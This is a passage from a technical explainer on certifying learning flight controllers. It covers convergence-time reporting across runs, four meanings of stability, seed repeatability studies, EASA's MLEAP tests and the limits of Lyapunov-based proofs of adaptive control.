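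Learning must have stopped the growth by that deadline, but it need not have finished. Suppose the growth rate starts at $\lambda$ and learning makes it decay as $\lambda e^{-t/T}$. The deviation then grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda T}$ in total. For the airplane with a doubling time of one second and room for the deviation to grow by a factor of 16, $T$ can be as long as four seconds. With that $T$, the growth rate would take 18.4 seconds to fall to 1% of its starting value, so a criterion of 1% within four seconds would be much stricter than this model requires. However, the model leaves no margin for gusts and assumes that learning improves the controller steadily from the first update. An oscillating learner may make the deviation grow faster for a while.

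Raising the adaptation gain can help meet a tight limit on convergence time, but Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh (2022) warn in *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* that aggressive learning can drive the actuators to their limits and excite motions that the design model leaves out. If no gain makes learning both fast and stable enough, the designers need a different algorithm, better initial weights, or an airplane that diverges more slowly.

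The budget is only as reliable as the assumed doubling time, which depends on the damage. Developers can calculate the doubling time for a list of failures and design for the shortest one, but the list will be incomplete, as it is for gain scheduling. If the machine remains stable without learning, the deadline depends on something other than doubling time. A vibration controller, for instance, has to settle before the shaking damages the structure or exhausts the crew.

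### Reporting many runs

A single run gives little information about convergence time, because starting weights, noise and damage vary from run to run. Jacklin and colleagues cite a measure that uses the average and standard deviation of the number of iterations a network needs to reach a set error on test data. These two numbers describe convergence time well if every run converges and the times cluster around the average, but in safety work both conditions may fail.

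In a hypothetical test of 100 simulated failures with a limit of 3 seconds, 90 runs settle in 1 second, five take 4 seconds, and five never settle. If the developers drop the five that never settled, the average is 1.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.7. The average plus two standard deviations is 2.5 seconds, which appears safely under the limit, although ten of the 100 runs missed it.

Now suppose they raise the gain, and 80 runs settle in 0.6 seconds while 20 diverge. The average settling time among the runs that settled has halved, but the number of failures has doubled. Developers who tune a controller by this average will move toward gains that lose the airplane more often. Lee and Lee plot training traces only for the 338 runs that did not blow up, which is reasonable in a study of how successful training behaves. A certification test that made the same selection would leave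 out the failures it is supposed to find.

Percentiles avoid the problem if runs that never settle count as longer than any that do. In the first example the median is 1 second, the 95th percentile is 4 seconds, and the 99th percentile has no value, because more than one run in a hundred failed. The report should also give the share of runs that met the limit, here 90%, and the time at which the tester stopped an unfinished run. If a run is still learning when a ten-second test ends, its convergence time is more than ten seconds, possibly infinite. Recording it as ten would make the average too low.

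Meterez and colleagues give an extreme example of how the average can differ from a typical run. At every step, a coin toss decides whether the error becomes zero or is multiplied by −2. After ten steps, on average 1,023 of every 1,024 runs have zero error, and the remaining one has an error 1,024 times as large as at the start. The average squared error doubles at every step, although any single run is almost certain to reach zero eventually. Percentiles such as the 99th would miss the rare run, and a test of 100 runs would miss it about nine times in ten. If one such run would cause a crash, the largest error is worth reporting along with the percentiles.

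Excluding unusual inputs can have the same effect as excluding failed runs. In their stability tests, Meterez and colleagues ran each setting with ten random seeds and reported the share of runs that diverged, meaning their loss reached 100. The results barely changed for any cutoff between 10 and 100,000. But they first removed the 1% of text sequences that produced the most extreme updates, because otherwise nearly every setting diverged after a single spike. This was reasonable because the spikes came partly from a simplification in the test. In an aircraft test, however, the rarest 1% of inputs may include the damage the controller was designed to handle.

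### Hours of offline training

None of these time limits apply to a frozen network, because slow training only uses more computing time. The stopping point still affects how well the network tolerates changes to its weights, as well as its accuracy. In *A Training-time Analysis of Robustness in Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Alippi randomly changed the weights of small networks by up to 5% at successive points in training and measured how much their performance suffered. Stopping slightly earlier or later could greatly change the loss in performance, even among networks with nearly the same test error. Alippi proposes collecting all the networks whose test error is close to the lowest and keeping the one whose performance suffers least. For a frozen network, an assessor's question about the stopping point is therefore about which network the developers chose, not how long training took.

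Training time affects safety when a faulty network must be repaired by a deadline, because the fleet keeps flying with that network until the corrected version arrives, unless the operator grounds the aircraft or switches the function off. The relevant limit is on the total time from discovering the fault to installing the approved replacement, which includes collecting new data and repeating the verification as well as training. If one training run takes ten hours and the developers train twenty networks to check that the result is repeatable, training alone takes 200 hours on a single machine, or more than eight days.

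## Four meanings of stability

Training twenty networks and comparing them tests one kind of stability. Engineers also use the word for at least three other properties, and they can easily offer evidence for one when the assessor needs another.

### What each one requires

*Learning stability* concerns the weights while they are changing. If $w_k$ stands for the weights after update $k$, learning is stable when there are limits $B$ and $V$ such that, for every $k$,

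$$\|w_k\| \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j=k}^{k+N-1}\|w_{j+1}-w_j\| \le V .$$

The double bars stand for the size of a vector. The limit $B$ rules out divergence, and the limit $V$ on how far the weights travel in any $N$ updates rules out large oscillations.

*Loop stability* concerns the machine and its controller together. Let $e(t)$ be the machine's deviation from the commanded state at time $t$. The loop is stable if

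$$\|e(0)\|\le r \ \Rightarrow\ \|e(t)\|\le R \ \text{ for all } t\ge 0 \ \text{ and }\ \|e(t)\|\le b \ \text{ for all } t\ge T .$$

If a gust pushes the airplane off course by no more than $r$, the airplane never strays more than $R$ off course, and after time $T$ it is back within a small band $b$.

*Trained-model stability* concerns one finished network $f$. For inputs $x$ and $x'$ in the range where the network will work, it requires

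$$\|x'-x\|\le\delta \ \Rightarrow\ \|f(x')-f(x)\|\le\varepsilon .$$

*Repeatability of training* concerns the procedure that produces networks. Let $A(S,s)$ be the network that results from training data $S$ and random seed $s$, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training is repeatable if, for any two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in only a few examples, and for seeds $s$ and $s'$ drawn at random,

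$$d\big(A(S,s),\,A(S',s')\big)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{with probability at least } 1-p .$$

The developers choose the distance $d$. It could be the largest difference between the two networks' outputs over a list of flight situations.

| Property | What the tester disturbs | What the tester measures | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning stability | Starting weights, incoming data | Size of the weights and how far they travel | While the network learns, on the ground or in flight |
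| Loop stability | The machine's state, for example with a gust | Deviation from the command over time | In simulation or operation of the whole loop |
| Repeatability of training | Seed, order or choice of training data | Difference in behavior between finished networks | After several complete training runs |
| Trained-model stability | The input to one finished network | Change in its output | After training |

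The four conditions rule nothing out until their parameters are given numerical values. For example, every network with bounded outputs has trained-model stability if $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

These properties have different names in different documents. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks in its guidance for evidence on repeatability and trained-model stability, and it commissioned a research project called MLEAP to find ways of supplying that evidence. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project from 2022 to 2024, and their findings are not EASA's official position. In slides on the project, EASA (2024) uses the formula above for trained-model stability for the training algorithm as well. The formula fits a training algorithm if $x$ stands for the training set and $f(x)$ for the trained network. Galibert,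 Belkacem and colleagues add in *MLEAP*, the executive summary of the final report, that EASA reserves "stability" for ordinary inputs and "robustness" for adverse ones, while the international standards bodies ISO and IEC tend to put both under robustness.

### Networks that have three and lack the fourth

Each of the four systems below lacks a different property and has the other three, so no property follows from the other three together.

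A well-trained network can still leave its control loop unstable. Suppose a machine's deviation grows by 20% per step unless the controller acts, so that $e_{k+1}=1.2e_k+u_k$, where $u$ is the command. A good controller commands $u=-0.25e$, and the deviation shrinks by 5% per step. Developers train a one-weight network to imitate this controller, with a common penalty on large weights, and the weight settles at −0.18. Training converges smoothly to this value from any starting point, and a small change in the network's input makes an even smaller change in its output. On the training data, where deviations stay below 0.1, the network's commands differ from the good controller's by at most 0.007. But with this network in the loop, the deviation grows by 2% per step and doubles every 35 steps.

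The weights can also diverge while the loop stays stable and every training run produces the same behavior. Suppose the command is $(w_1+w_2)e$, with the two weights adding up to −0.25, and a rounding error adds 0.001 to $w_1$ and subtracts 0.001 from $w_2$ at every update. The sum stays at −0.25, so the behavior doesn't change, but after an hour at 80 updates a second, each weight has moved by 288. This drift would never matter in exact arithmetic. A flight computer keeps a limited number of digits, however, so as the weights grow, the rounding error in their sum eventually becomes large enough to affect the command.

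A neural network that learns to switch a heater fully on below 20 °C and off above it lacks trained-model stability, because a change in the reading from 19.99 to 20.01 °C takes its output from maximum to zero. The room still stays within a degree or so of 20 °C, and every training run produces the same rule.

The last case is two networks that differ only in their random seed. They control a machine whose deviation, $e$, shrinks by 5% per step without control. Both were trained on deviations of up to 10 degrees, where they learned to command $u=-0.25e$, and they are equally accurate on test data from that range. Beyond 10 degrees, the first network keeps correcting in proportion to the deviation, while the second never commands more than it did at 10 degrees. At a deviation of 30 degrees, the first commands a correction of 7.5 and the second 2.5. Both bring the machine back, but the first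 needs four steps to get below 10 degrees and the second needs six, and a crew that practiced with one would not expect the behavior of the other.

### Removing one example: uniform stability

The best-known mathematical treatment of repeatability changes the training data by a single example. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff published it in 2002. Let $A_S$ be the result of training on a set $S$ of $m$ examples, $A_{S\setminus i}$ the result when example $i$ is missing, and $\ell(A_S,z)$ the loss on some example $z$. The algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if, for every possible training set $S$ and every $i$,

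$$\sup_z \big|\ell(A_S,z)-\ell(A_{S\setminus i},z)\big| \le \beta .$$

Here $\sup_z$ means the worst case over all examples that could occur, so leaving out any one training example must not change the loss on any example by more than $\beta$.

This property limits how much worse the trained system does on new data than on its training data. Write $R$ for the average loss over all data that could occur, $R_{\text{emp}}$ for the average loss on the training set, and $M$ for the largest possible loss. With probability at least $1-p$,

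$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + 2\beta + (4m\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{2m}} .$$

With 10,000 training examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most 0.061 if $\beta$ is 0.0001, which could be useful to an assessor. The margin is 0.50 if $\beta$ is 0.001 and 4.9 if $\beta$ is 0.01. A margin of 4.9 is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore helps only if $\beta$ shrinks quickly as the data grow. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that it does for some methods, such as linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, where $\beta$ is proportional to $1/m$.

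Large networks fail this test because the definition covers every possible training set, including unrealistic ones. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image classifiers can perfectly fit training images with randomly assigned labels. If developers leave out one such image, the remaining data contain no information about its label, so the retrained network will probably get it wrong although the original got it right. The worst-case $\beta$ is then a large fraction of the maximum loss. With $\beta=0.5$, the margin in the example above is about 246. The network may be much more stable on realistic data, but the bound does not take that into account.

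MLEAP tried 17 bounds of this general kind, some based on uniform stability. According to EASA's slides, the bounds that developers could compute before training were vacuous for networks with far more weights than examples, and those computed after training were tighter but still too loose for deep networks. Galibert and colleagues report precise bounds for networks of moderate size. According to the slides, a small network also needs a large volume of data for the bounds to be precise.

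Even a tight bound would have two limitations. It assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the conditions the system will meet, which is rarely true of a set of recorded flights. It also compares losses rather than actions, and a network that steers 5 degrees too far left can have the same loss as one that steers 5 degrees too far right.

### Changing only the seed

The effect of the seed is simpler to study by experiment, because a developer only has to repeat the training with a different seed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the concern to 2018 experiments by Henderson and colleagues, who changed only the seed and obtained learning curves that did not overlap. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a network, called a policy, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score.

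Replaying the same seed does not show that training is repeatable in the sense an assessor needs. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulator built to give identical results from identical starting conditions. Its developers trained ten policies on a hovering task for 500,000 steps each, five with one shared seed and five with different seeds, and tested every saved version on the same 20 episodes. The learning curves of the five runs with a shared seed coincided, while those of the other five spread widely. Training was deterministic, as the NASA group said of adaptive software in 2005, but its results depended on the seed.

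Training runs can converge and still produce different results from seed to seed. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) describes policies that choose doses in early drug trials, trained with five seeds at each of two learning rates. The runs leveled off after roughly 500 to 1,000 iterations at the higher rate and 1,500 to 2,000 at the lower, and neither the training score nor the share of correct doses showed a significant trend late in training. Results still varied so much across seeds that the experiment could not establish which learning rate was better.

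The clearest evidence from a physical machine comes from *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026). A small robot arm had to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds while two red balls lay nearby. Cowling trained several kinds of policy to imitate recorded human demonstrations. Policies of the same kind with the same amount of data were trained on the same demonstrations, and their seeds changed only the order of the data, the noise and, where they were random, the starting weights. Cowling then tested each policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls.

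With 100 demonstrations, one seed of the Diffusion Policy method succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. If the two seeds were equally good, all six successes would fall in the smaller group by chance only about once in 2,800 experiments, though the result is less surprising than that because the pair was chosen for being extreme. Four seeds of another method, ACT, succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts with the same number of demonstrations, so the worst seed succeeded in at least 7 of 10.

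Cowling also measured how much of such a difference comes from the test itself. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the ten arrangements, its number of successes changed by 2 on average, about as much as if each result were a coin toss. Two seeds that score 5 and 7 out of 10 may therefore be equally good, so a developer who wants to compare seeds has to test each one several times.

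Repeatability can also improve as training proceeds. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports on simulated robots that learned four handling tasks in six rounds, with three seeds and 40 trials per result. When inserting a rod, the three seeds succeeded in 82.5%, 87.5% and 95% of trials after the third round, and in 95%, 95% and 97.5% after the last. Stopping early on this task would have made the result depend more on the seed. On the hardest task, the final rates ranged from 82.5% to 92.5%, or 33 to 37 successes out of 40, a spread that may be only test noise.

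Two policies with the same success rate can still behave differently. If each is right 95% of the time, they can disagree in up to 10% of cases when they fail on different ones. Even at 99.9%, they can disagree in up to one case out of 500. The success rates in these studies don't measure this disagreement, so a test of repeatability has to compare what the networks do case by case. It should include the rare states where training data are thin.

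A property that nobody trained for may vary most between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with the same objective and measured how much its behavior depended on its reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The effect was statistically significant within each run, so anyone who had trained only once could have drawn a firm conclusion that another seed could have reversed. The study concerns models that give reasons for their actions, not control loops.

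The number of seeds needed depends on the task. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety limits, reports the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the average final score. Averaged over its tasks, the half-width was about 90% of the score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. Using few seeds can therefore make training look more repeatable than it is.

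These intervals describe an average over seeds, which suits researchers comparing training methods. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) recommends that others reproduce the averages rather than individual runs, because two independent groups of runs on the same racing task had different outcomes. But an aircraft uses a single trained network, which may be worse than the average. If one training run in ten produces a bad network, there is a 59% chance that five runs will all produce good ones, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad network.

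Variation between seeds is informative even for a frozen network. If equally good networks disagree in some states, the training data did not determine the answer there, and those states need the most testing. If developers plan to retrain the network or to use tests of one network as evidence for another, repeatability itself becomes a requirement.

### MLEAP's tests on data and inputs

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the full report of the MLEAP project, tests repeatability and trained-model stability on the same small network. The network, trained on about 1,000 images, classifies 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images from the Rosetta space mission by whether they contain craters.

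To test repeatability, the team gradually removed training images, keeping the two classes balanced, and retrained each time. Accuracy started at about 97% and swung by up to 20%. It dropped sharply when about 10% of the images had been removed and recovered at about 12%. The crater images responsible for the drop mostly showed craters from directly above, while those responsible for the recovery showed them at a slant. The team concluded that the network had formed two sub-categories of crater and lost accuracy whenever one outnumbered the other.

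They then removed one image of each class at a time and put it back before removing the next. Accuracy on separate test data fell steeply after they removed certain images, mostly from the crater class, and the report does not establish why. A test like this needs a control in which developers retrain on the complete data with new seeds. Otherwise they cannot tell whether accuracy changed because an image was missing or because the network comes out differently each time it is trained.

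Other networks were steadier. A heartbeat classifier with 50,000 examples per class kept its accuracy on its own training data until more than 80% of the examples were removed, and then lost a few percentage points, though its accuracy on test data varied more. EASA's slides on an aircraft damage detector show steady accuracy on one kind of dent until 75% of the fine-tuning data were removed. On another kind, accuracy stayed at about 0.1 until 55% were removed. That result is stable by the test's measure, but the detector is useless for such dents, so a repeatability criterion also needs a minimum performance requirement.

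The slides describe the requirement as rather easy to test, but with a high risk that it will be difficult to fulfill and little scientific work behind it. Galibert and colleagues consider only statistical methods suitable, because a training algorithm is probably still too large for formal proof. Adding slightly rotated copies of the training images showed promise as a remedy. On a dataset of clothing images, it helped a network keep its accuracy as the team removed data, even with about 90% of it gone.

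Formal proof can establish the stability of a trained model, at least for small networks. The tool computes a region that contains every output the network could give for a range of inputs. If the whole region lies on one side of the decision line, every input in the range gets the same answer. For the crater network, the tool proved stability for 1,129 of 1,312 images when every pixel could vary by up to one brightness level, but for only 72 when pixels could vary by up to two. A more precise method of computing the region, which needs more computation, raised these numbers to 1,212 and 157.

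A failed proof doesn't show that the network is unstable, because the computed region is always somewhat too large. The more precise method proved stability for more than twice as many images at two levels, so part of the collapse came from the less precise one. The test doesn't show how much of the remainder is a real weakness.

The team could prove more when it limited the disturbance to the kind the camera would actually encounter. Radiation in space leaves thin bright streaks on an image. The tool proved 99.8% of the images stable against streaks of up to 15 brightness levels, and 50.3% against streaks of up to the maximum of 255. At the maximum, it proved 67.5% of the images in one class stable and 24.6% in the other, a difference the team attributed to inadequate training on one of the classes.

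The crater network's answer is thus provably steady under one-level noise for most images, but its training is sensitive to the loss of a few examples. An assessor who saw only the proofs would learn nothing about how the next version might behave.

### Staying close to the previous version

Developers can also make repeatability part of the training objective. In *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024) consider a hospital that retrains its prediction models as new patient data arrive. Each new model may be slightly more accurate but weight the evidence quite differently, and physicians who had learned when to trust the old model may stop trusting either.

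Their method trains a sequence of models $f_1,\dots,f_B$ on growing data sets $D_1,\dots,D_B$ and keeps neighboring models as similar as possible, provided that none of them is much worse than the best available:

$$\min \sum_{b=1}^{B-1} d(f_b,f_{b+1}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(f_b,D_b)\le(1+\alpha)\,\min_f L(f,D_b)\ \text{ for every } b .$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the largest fractional increase over the best possible loss that the developers will accept for stability. With $\alpha=0.02$ and a best possible loss of 0.100, they accept any model with a loss of up to 0.102 and choose the sequence of models that changes least. Only the last model goes into use, and the earlier ones are included to favor a model that changes smoothly when data are added.

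Bertsimas and colleagues tested this method on regression models, decision trees and neural networks, and deployed it in production at a large American hospital for models that predict patients' risk of death. On average, giving up 2% of predictive power made the models 30% more stable. If the new data differ strongly from the old, the limit on the loss forces the model to fit the new data.

The distance $d$ can compare weights, the importance of each input, or predictions. If the method were applied to a controller, comparing outputs would be the better choice, because distant weights can give identical commands, as the example with $w_1$ and $w_2$ shows. An average over ordinary flight could still hide a large change in a rare state, which is a reason to use the largest difference over a list of critical states.

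Small changes between releases also add up. If each release may differ from the last by one degree of commanded pitch in some state, the tenth may differ from the first by nine degrees. A crew that trained on the first release, or an assessor who relies on its flight tests, needs a limit on how far a new release may differ from the first as well as from the previous one. Such limits also have a drawback, because staying close to an old network preserves its mistakes, possibly including the one that prompted the retraining.

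## What a Lyapunov proof of stable learning establishes

When a controller learns in flight, developers have no time to compare its versions on the ground first, as they can with two releases. Tests also cover only some of the conditions the controller may meet, so engineers look for a proof that covers them all. Most such proofs use a method that the Russian mathematician Alexander Lyapunov published in 1892.

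### An energy that never rises

*Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a set of lecture slides by a Boeing engineer, introduces the method by observing that a mechanical system that keeps losing energy must eventually come to rest. A weight on a spring, for example, has energy from its motion and energy stored in the spring. If a damper removes energy whenever the weight moves, we can tell, without solving the equations of motion, that the weight must eventually stop.

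Lyapunov's second method extends the idea to systems without physical energy. Someone proposes a function $V$ of the system's state that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, then calculates how fast $V$ changes as the system moves. If $V$ never rises, it is a Lyapunov function, and a system that starts close to the desired state stays close. If $V$ falls everywhere except at the desired state, the system also approaches that state. The method does not include a general way to find a Lyapunov function, and failing to find one does not prove that the system is unstable.

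### The smallest adaptive loop

Suppose a machine's deviation $x$ changes at the rate $\dot x = ax + u$, where $u$ is the command and $a$ is an unknown constant. If $a$ is positive, the deviation grows on its own. The controller commands $u=-kx$, so $\dot x=(a-k)x$, and any gain $k$ above $a$ would stop the growth. Since $a$ is unknown, the controller learns $k$ by the rule $\dot k = gx^2$, where $g$ is the adaptation gain. Under this rule, $k$ rises as long as $x$ is not zero.

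For the proof, choose any number $k^*$ above $a$ and let

$$V=\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g}.$$

Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = (a-k)x^2+(k-k^*)x^2 = -(k^*-a)\,x^2 .$$

The form of the learning rule makes the unknown gain error cancel. The controller never needs $k^*$, which appears only in the proof. Since $V$ cannot rise above its starting value, $x$ and $k$ stay bounded, which keeps $\dot V$ from changing too abruptly. $V$ also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Barbalat's lemma then shows that $\dot V$ goes to zero, and so does the deviation.

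The proof is short, yet its result holds for every $a$, every positive $g$ and every starting point. But $V$ measures the deviation and the gain error together, while $\dot V$ depends only on the deviation, so $V$ stops falling once $x$ is zero, whatever the value of $k$. The proof therefore gives neither the final gain nor the loop's settling time.

This loop is simple enough to solve exactly. With starting values $x_0$ and $k_0$, and $R=\sqrt{g x_0^2+(k_0-a)^2}$,

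$$x(t)=\frac{R}{\sqrt g}\,\operatorname{sech}(Rt+c),\qquad k(t)=a+R\tanh(Rt+c),\qquad \tanh c=\frac{k_0-a}{R}.$$

The gain ends at $a+R$. The table shows three runs with $a=1$ and $k_0=0$.

| Adaptation gain $g$ | Starting deviation | Largest deviation | Time until $x$ stays below 0.05 | Final $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.5 s | 2.41 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.005 | 0.38 s | 11.05 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 9.0 s | 2.00 |

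The same proof covers all three runs. Raising $g$ from 1 to 100 makes the loop settle about nine times faster, but the gain ends at 11, when anything above 1 would have been enough. In the last run, the deviation starts well inside the band and grows a hundredfold before the controller has learned enough to stop it, because a tiny deviation produces almost no learning. An airplane damaged in steady flight is in a similar position.

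The proof does bound how far the deviation can grow. Letting $k^*$ approach $a$ shows that $x$ never exceeds $\sqrt{x_0^2+(k_0-a)^2/g}$, and the largest deviation in each run equals this bound exactly. The proof also bounds the total time $x$ spends outside a band of width $\varepsilon$. While $x$ is outside, $V$ falls by at least $(k^*-a)\varepsilon^2$ per second, so the total cannot exceed $V(0)/\big((k^*-a)\varepsilon^2\big)$. For the first run and a band of 0.05, the best choice of $k^*$ gives a bound of 966 seconds, although the loop settles in 3.5 seconds. Both bounds depend on $a$, which is unknown.

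### From one gain to a neural network

A neural network replaces the single gain when the machine's unknown behavior is a curve. In the simplest design, the network adds up fixed curves $\beta(x)$, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. If $W^*$ is the best possible set of weights, the unknown behavior is

$$f(x)=W^{*\mathsf T}\beta(x)+\epsilon(x),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the approximation error that remains even with the best weights. Suppose the deviation obeys $\dot x=f(x)+u+d$, where $d$ is an outside disturbance such as wind. The controller commands $u=-\lambda x-\hat W^{\mathsf T}\beta(x)$, where $\hat W$ holds the current weights, and updates them by $\dot{\hat W}=\Gamma x\beta(x)$, with adaptation gain $\Gamma$. With the same kind of $V$, the weight errors cancel again, but the approximation error and the disturbance do not:

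$$\dot V=-\lambda x^2+x(\epsilon+d)\ \le\ -|x|\,(\lambda|x|-D),$$

where $D$ is the largest possible size of $\epsilon+d$. $V$ is now sure to fall only while $|x|$ is larger than $D/\lambda$. With $D=0.2$ and $\lambda=2$, that means outside a band of 0.1.

The usual goal for such systems is therefore a weaker property, uniform ultimate boundedness. Lavretsky's definition is essentially the second half of the loop-stability condition given earlier, that the state stays within a bound $B$ from some time $T$ on. This is close to what an assessor needs, but many theorems prove only that some $T$ exists.

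Even the existence of $T$ can depend on the exact bound. One of Lavretsky's examples has two variables whose distance $r$ from the origin satisfies $\frac{d}{dt}r^2=-2r^2(r^2-9)$. A path that starts outside the circle of radius 3 slows down as it approaches the circle and never enters it, so the slides are not quite right to conclude that every path enters in a finite time. A path that starts at a radius of 10 does get inside a radius of 3.01, in only 0.27 seconds.

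### Keeping the weights from drifting

Inside the band, $V$ can rise, and the calculation does not limit the growth of the weights. For example, adding a constant disturbance $d$ to the one-gain loop gives $\dot x=(a-k)x+d$. The deviation settles near $d/(k-a)$, which is never zero, so the rule keeps raising $k$. The cube of $k-a$ grows by about $3gd^2$ per second. With $a=1$, $g=100$ and $d=0.1$, the gain is about 24 after an hour and 49 after ten hours. The deviation keeps shrinking as the gain grows, so anyone who watches only the tracking error will think the control is improving.

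Designers prevent such drift by changing the update law in one of three common ways. *Projection* stops an update that would push the weights past a chosen limit. *Sigma-modification* adds a leak that pulls the weights back toward zero in proportion to their size. *E-modification*, which Narendra and Annaswamy published in 1987, also makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so there is no leak when the error is zero. The table compares them in the one-gain loop with $a=1$, $g=100$, a leak factor $\sigma$ of 0.01, a starting deviation of 1 and a starting gain of 0.

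| Update law | No disturbance | Constant disturbance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\dot k=gx^2$ | $x$ goes to 0, $k$ ends at 11.05 | $k$ grows without limit |
| Projection with $k\le 15$ | $x$ goes to 0, $k$ ends at 11.05 | $x$ ends at 0.007, $k$ at 15 |
| Sigma: $\dot k=g(x^2-\sigma k)$ | $x$ ends at 0.10 in size, $k$ at 1 | $x$ ends at 0.13, $k$ at 1.75 |
| E: $\dot k=g(x^2-\sigma \lvert x\rvert k)$ | $x$ goes to 0, $k$ ends near 10 | $x$ ends at 0.037, $k$ at 3.7 |

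With sigma-modification, the deviation no longer goes to zero even when nothing disturbs the machine. During calm periods, the leak erases what the controller has learned until $k$ falls below 1, the deviation grows, and learning starts again. Projection gives the smallest deviation here, but somebody has to choose the limit. If damage raised $a$ to 20, a controller with a limit of 15 could never stabilize the machine.

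For the neural network, sigma-modification changes the update to $\dot{\hat W}=\Gamma(x\beta-\sigma\hat W)$. A few lines of algebra then give

$$\dot V\le -cV+M,\qquad c=\min(\lambda,\sigma\Gamma),\qquad M=\frac{D^2}{2\lambda}+\frac{\sigma\|W^*\|^2}{2}.$$

$V$ therefore falls exponentially toward $M/c$ or below, and the deviation ends up within $\sqrt{2M/c}$. If $\lambda=2$ and $D=0.2$ as before, and the best weights have size 3, this bound is 0.96 for $\Gamma=10$ and $\sigma=0.1$, with nearly all of it coming from the leak. For $\Gamma=1000$ and $\sigma=0.002$, the bound is 0.14.

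In the second case the proof also gives a time. If the deviation starts at 1 and the weights start at zero, the deviation is within 0.2 after 1.9 seconds and stays there. An assessor could use that result if the developers could show that, for an airplane with unforeseen damage, $D$ is at most 0.2 and the best weights are no larger than 3. The calculation also gives the developers a reason to choose a very large adaptation gain.

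### Premises that fail in a real machine

A large gain is harmless in the equations above because they assume that the command acts on the machine at once. Real actuators lag behind their commands. Suppose the command in the one-gain loop has to pass through two stages, such as a valve and a hydraulic cylinder, that each respond with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. For $a=1$, the loop is then stable only if $k$ is between 1 and 16.2. With $g=1$ and a starting deviation of 1, the learned gain ends near 3, and the loop settles. With $g=100$, the gain passes 16.2 within about 0.15 seconds, before the command has had much effect. The rule can only raise $k$, so the deviation oscillates with growing amplitude. The original proof covers every positive $g$, but only for a machine without this lag.

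Engineers call such lags unmodeled dynamics and have known about the problem for decades. Early theory relied on persistently exciting signals and on a condition called strict positive realness, which roughly means that the system's output lags its input by less than 90 degrees at every frequency. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that small additional time constants can violate the second condition and cause several kinds of instability. Nguyen and Jacklin (2010), in *Stability, Convergence, and Verification and Validation Challenges of Neural Net Adaptive Flight Control*, examine how unmodeled dynamics affect a neural network's learning law and propose improvements based on optimal estimation. A projection limit of 15 would also keep the example stable, but choosing that limit requires knowing about the lags.

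The proof also assumes that the command pushes in the expected direction. If the machine responds in reverse, then $\dot x=ax-u$ and the learned gain makes the deviation grow faster. With $a=1$, $g=1$, $x_0=1$ and $k_0=0$, the solution is $x=1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite after one second. In 1983 Roger Nussbaum showed that a more complicated rule can stabilize such a machine even when the sign of its response is unknown. The rule switches between positive and negative gains until one works, and the deviation may become large in the meantime.

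The proof also assumes that the uncertainty is matched, meaning that the unknown part enters the same equation as the command, so the command can cancel it. Aircraft models often satisfy this for rotation, because the ailerons, elevators and rudder act directly on the roll, pitch and yaw rates. Damage that reduces the wing's lift also changes the airplane's vertical motion, which the elevators control mainly by first changing its pitch. A network that corrects the pitch rate therefore cannot cancel the loss of lift directly.

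### What would bound the time

Exponential convergence gives a settling time. If a proof shows that $\|x(t)\|\le\alpha\|x(0)\|e^{-\rho t}$, the state is within $\varepsilon$ after at most

$$T=\frac1\rho\ln\frac{\alpha\|x(0)\|}{\varepsilon}.$$

The rate $\rho$ for the learned parameters usually depends on excitation. In another of Lavretsky's examples, the tracking error $e$ and the parameter error $\theta$ follow $\dot e=-e+\theta w$ and $\dot\theta=-ew$, where $w$ is the input signal. A Lyapunov function shows that $e$ goes to zero for any bounded, continuous $w$. If $w$ stays at 1, both errors shrink at 0.5 per second, and the parameter error falls to about 1% of its initial value in roughly nine seconds. If $w$ stays at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01 per second, and the same reduction takes nearly eight minutes. A criterion that relies on an exponential rate therefore needs a guaranteed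 level of excitation.

Fixed-time results avoid the dependence on the starting state. Andrey Polyakov published a widely used version in 2012. If

$$\dot V\le-\alpha V^{p}-\beta V^{q},\qquad 0<p<1<q,$$

then $V$ reaches zero within

$$T\le\frac{1}{\alpha(1-p)}+\frac{1}{\beta(q-1)},$$

however large it was at the start. The term with $q$ brings $V$ down to 1 within the second of these times, and the term with $p$ takes it from 1 to zero within the first.

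For example, suppose a controller can set the rate of change of the deviation to $\dot x=-x^{1/3}-x^3$. With $V=x^2$, this gives $\alpha=\beta=2$, $p=2/3$ and $q=2$, so the deviation vanishes within 2 seconds from any starting point. But at a deviation of 13 degrees, the controller must command about 2,200 degrees per second. If it updates this command only 80 times a second and holds it constant in between, the deviation goes from 13 to −14.5 degrees at the first step and grows from there. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes unlimited actuators and continuous updates. If $V$ includes weight errors, the designer also needs enough excitation to reveal them.

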